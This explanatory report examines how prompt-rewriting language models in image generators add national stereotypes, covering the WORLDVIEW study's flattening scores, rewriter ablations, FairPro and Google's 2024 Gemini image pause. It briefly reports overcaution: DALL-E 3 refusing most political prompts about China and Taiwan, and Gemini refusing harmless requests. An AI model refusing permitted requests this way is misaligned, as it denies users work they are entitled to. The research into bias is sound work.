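| Mexico | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel, picado | picado, papel, talavera, mural, tacos | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial, talavera |
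| Finland (prompts in Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine | nordic, snowy, winter, snow, pine | pine, nordic, snow, birch, lake |
| Switzerland (prompts in German) | alps, chalet, alpine, snow, lake | alps, alpine, mountain, snow, chalet | alps, chalet, snow, alpine, valley |
| United States | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead, candid | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper, oak |

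Urman and colleagues conclude that the same stereotypes recur in all three systems, which is clearly true of Egypt's pyramids and Finland's snow but less true of Mexico. "Sombrero" is among the top ten words for Mexico in DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 but not in GPT-Image-1.5, which more often added cut-paper banners (*papel picado*) and painted Talavera pottery. For Egypt, Imagen 4 also added koshary, an ordinary street food, although pyramids still came first.

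Switzerland and Finland had the highest flattening scores. All the Swiss scores were above 0.48, and Finland reached 0.55 with GPT-Image-1.5 when the prompts were in Swedish. One of the top ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts for these countries. For the prompt "a lawyer in Finland", GPT-Image-1.5's rewriter put the lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings. Flattening therefore doesn't simply separate Western countries from the rest.

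But the ranking depends partly on the formula. The team says it used an ordinary average to penalise countries that score high on one part and low on the other, but an ordinary average doesn't do this. Switzerland's typical scores, 0.18 for prevalence and 0.90 for spread, average 0.54. A geometric mean, the square root of the two parts multiplied together, would give 0.40 and put Switzerland below a country with 0.45 on both. The spread figures are easier to interpret, because a rewriter that adds Alps or chalets to nearly every Swiss prompt is reducing Switzerland to a stereotype whatever the formula.

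The choice of countries also affects which words look distinctive. Cameroon is the only country in the benchmark from sub-Saharan Africa, and the most distinctive word GPT-Image-1.5 added for it was "african". If the benchmark had also included Ghana and Kenya, that word would not have looked distinctive, and Cameroon might have scored lower with the same prompts.

Neither score measures harm. The researchers decided which words were stereotypes by reading the lists, and they acknowledge that people from these places might disagree. A stereotype can also be fairly harmless, as the Swiss evaluators of Gemini's images found, and Finns might feel the same about snow in every picture.

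DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about China and 66% of those about Taiwan, even after up to 25 attempts per prompt, compared with less than 17% for English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 refused none. The scores exclude refused prompts because a refused request returns no rewritten text.

### Does the rewriter cause the stereotypes?

Across the three systems, an average of between 33% and 46% of the words that distinguished a country's images had already distinguished its rewritten prompts. This overlap doesn't show whether the rewriter or the image model was responsible, because an image model could draw pyramids for Egypt even if the rewritten prompt didn't mention them.

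To find out, the team ran both the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions through each of two open image models that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, keeping all other settings the same. Another AI model then described every image, and the team calculated flattening from the descriptions.

| Country in the prompt | SDXL, original | SDXL, rewritten | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, rewritten |
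|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| United Kingdom | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| United States | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Some of these scores are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two fractions. The team seems to have added prevalence and spread here instead of averaging them, so the numbers can't be compared with the 0.55 for Finland.

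Flattening rose in every row, but Britain accounts for about half of the total rise with SDXL and four-fifths with FLUX.2. Without Britain, the FLUX.2 average would have risen by only about 0.04. The strongest evidence that rewriting causes stereotypes therefore comes from a Western country that the rewriters had marked very little.

Counts of single words are more convincing than the averages. With FLUX.2, the word "union", mostly from "Union Jack", appeared in descriptions of 12% of the British images made from original prompts and 40% of those made from rewritten prompts. For the Australian images, "desert" rose from 0% to 14%. Only the prompts changed, so the rewriting must have caused these increases.

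India was different because the image models produced stereotypes even from the original prompts. FLUX.2 drew bindis, dhotis and curry often enough for these words to be distinctive, and the rewriter added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (patterns drawn on the ground). With SDXL, rewriting the prompts barely changed markedness for India, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Better training pictures could therefore still remove much of the problem for India.

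Rewriting may have removed one stereotype of India. The word "unpaved" appeared in the descriptions of 6.7% of the Indian images SDXL made from original prompts and none of those it made from rewritten prompts. Basu and colleagues had treated dirt roads as a sign of the poverty that generators add to images of some countries. Urman's team interprets the change as cultural details replacing generic ones, but an Indian viewer might prefer an image with marigolds to one with a dirt road.

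The test covered four English-speaking countries and one rewriter, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model the researchers chose themselves. They later added Switzerland. Translating the Swiss prompts into German, French or Italian introduced unrelated words such as "billboard", while rewriting them introduced "fondue" and "lederhosen", though lederhosen are more Bavarian and Austrian than Swiss.

None of this shows how much the rewriter contributes in a commercial product, where the image model may respond differently. Developers could switch off the rewriter in Imagen 4, so someone could have measured its effect there by running all 8,960 prompts with and without it. Google scheduled the model's shutdown for August 2026, so that test is probably no longer possible.

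It is also unclear whether the stereotypes come from this rewriter in particular or from adding detail at all. A British person asked to expand "a street in the UK" to 60 words might mention a red telephone box too. Rewrites by people from each country would be a fair comparison, but nobody seems to have collected any.

### What a better image dataset can't fix

Fine-tuning an image model on thousands of good photographs of Egyptians in gyms, football grounds and parks will not stop it from drawing pyramids if the rewriter still adds them to the prompt. A model that follows prompts closely will draw them more reliably. The same would apply to SCoFT's fine-tuned models if a company put a rewriter in front of them. Urman and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about efforts to remove bias from the image model alone.

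Changing the rewriter should take much less work than retraining an image model, since it may need only different instructions. Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested this on open models in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*. They studied race, gender, age and appearance in images of people at work, not national cultures. They compared eight image generators and found that those using a large language model to interpret prompts produced less varied people than those with simpler text encoders. The generators also differ in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the language models are the cause.

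Their better evidence comes from comparing the same model with and without its system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions to the language model about how to interpret requests. When the researchers removed these instructions, the internal representation of neutral prompts such as "a botanist" became less associated with one gender. Their method, FairPro, has the language model write new instructions for each request after considering which stereotypes the request might trigger. This made the people in the images more varied and hardly changed scores on a standard test of how well images matched their prompts (0.877 to 0.874 for one model). It added 5% to that model's computing time and 23% to another's.

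A rewriter could also help when a user in Chennai asks for "a bride" and gets white gowns. If the product had the user's location, the rewriter could specify a Tamil wedding, which might be enough if the image model can already draw one. But adding silk saris to every request from Chennai would reduce Tamil culture to a stereotype, as these systems do with Finnish culture.

Google and OpenAI announced that all three systems in the WORLDVIEW study were due to shut down by December 2026, so the exact scores are out of date (OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* covers DALL-E 3, and its list of retired models covers GPT-Image-1.5). OpenAI still rewrites prompts for its newer image models and lets developers read the result, so researchers could repeat the study on those models. Urman's team couldn't include xAI's system because xAI stopped returning its rewritten prompts around March 2026.

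### The Gemini image pause

Adding diversity automatically can also go wrong, as it did for Google in 2024. At the start of February, Google began letting users of its Gemini app generate images of people. Users soon got pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for images of white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Google paused the feature on 22 February.

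Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to be the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

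Raghavan didn't say how the tuning worked. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* attributed the errors to Gemini rewriting users' prompts to add diversity. A news report in the AI Incident Database said only that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" before the prompt reached the image model, much as OpenAI had started doing in July 2022. If these reports are right, more pictures of Vikings in the training data would not have prevented the errors.

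Raghavan acknowledged that some of the images were offensive as well as inaccurate. The Nazis persecuted Black people, so an image of a Black soldier in Nazi uniform shows a member of a victimised group as a perpetrator.

FairPro might not have prevented this. It is designed to preserve whatever the user specifies, but a request for "a Viking" doesn't specify an ethnicity. A language model might infer one, though Park and colleagues tested only prompts based on occupations. Their bias score wouldn't have detected the mistake either. It measures how far the people in a set of images are from an even mix, so a set of Vikings divided equally among ethnic groups would get a perfect score for ethnicity.
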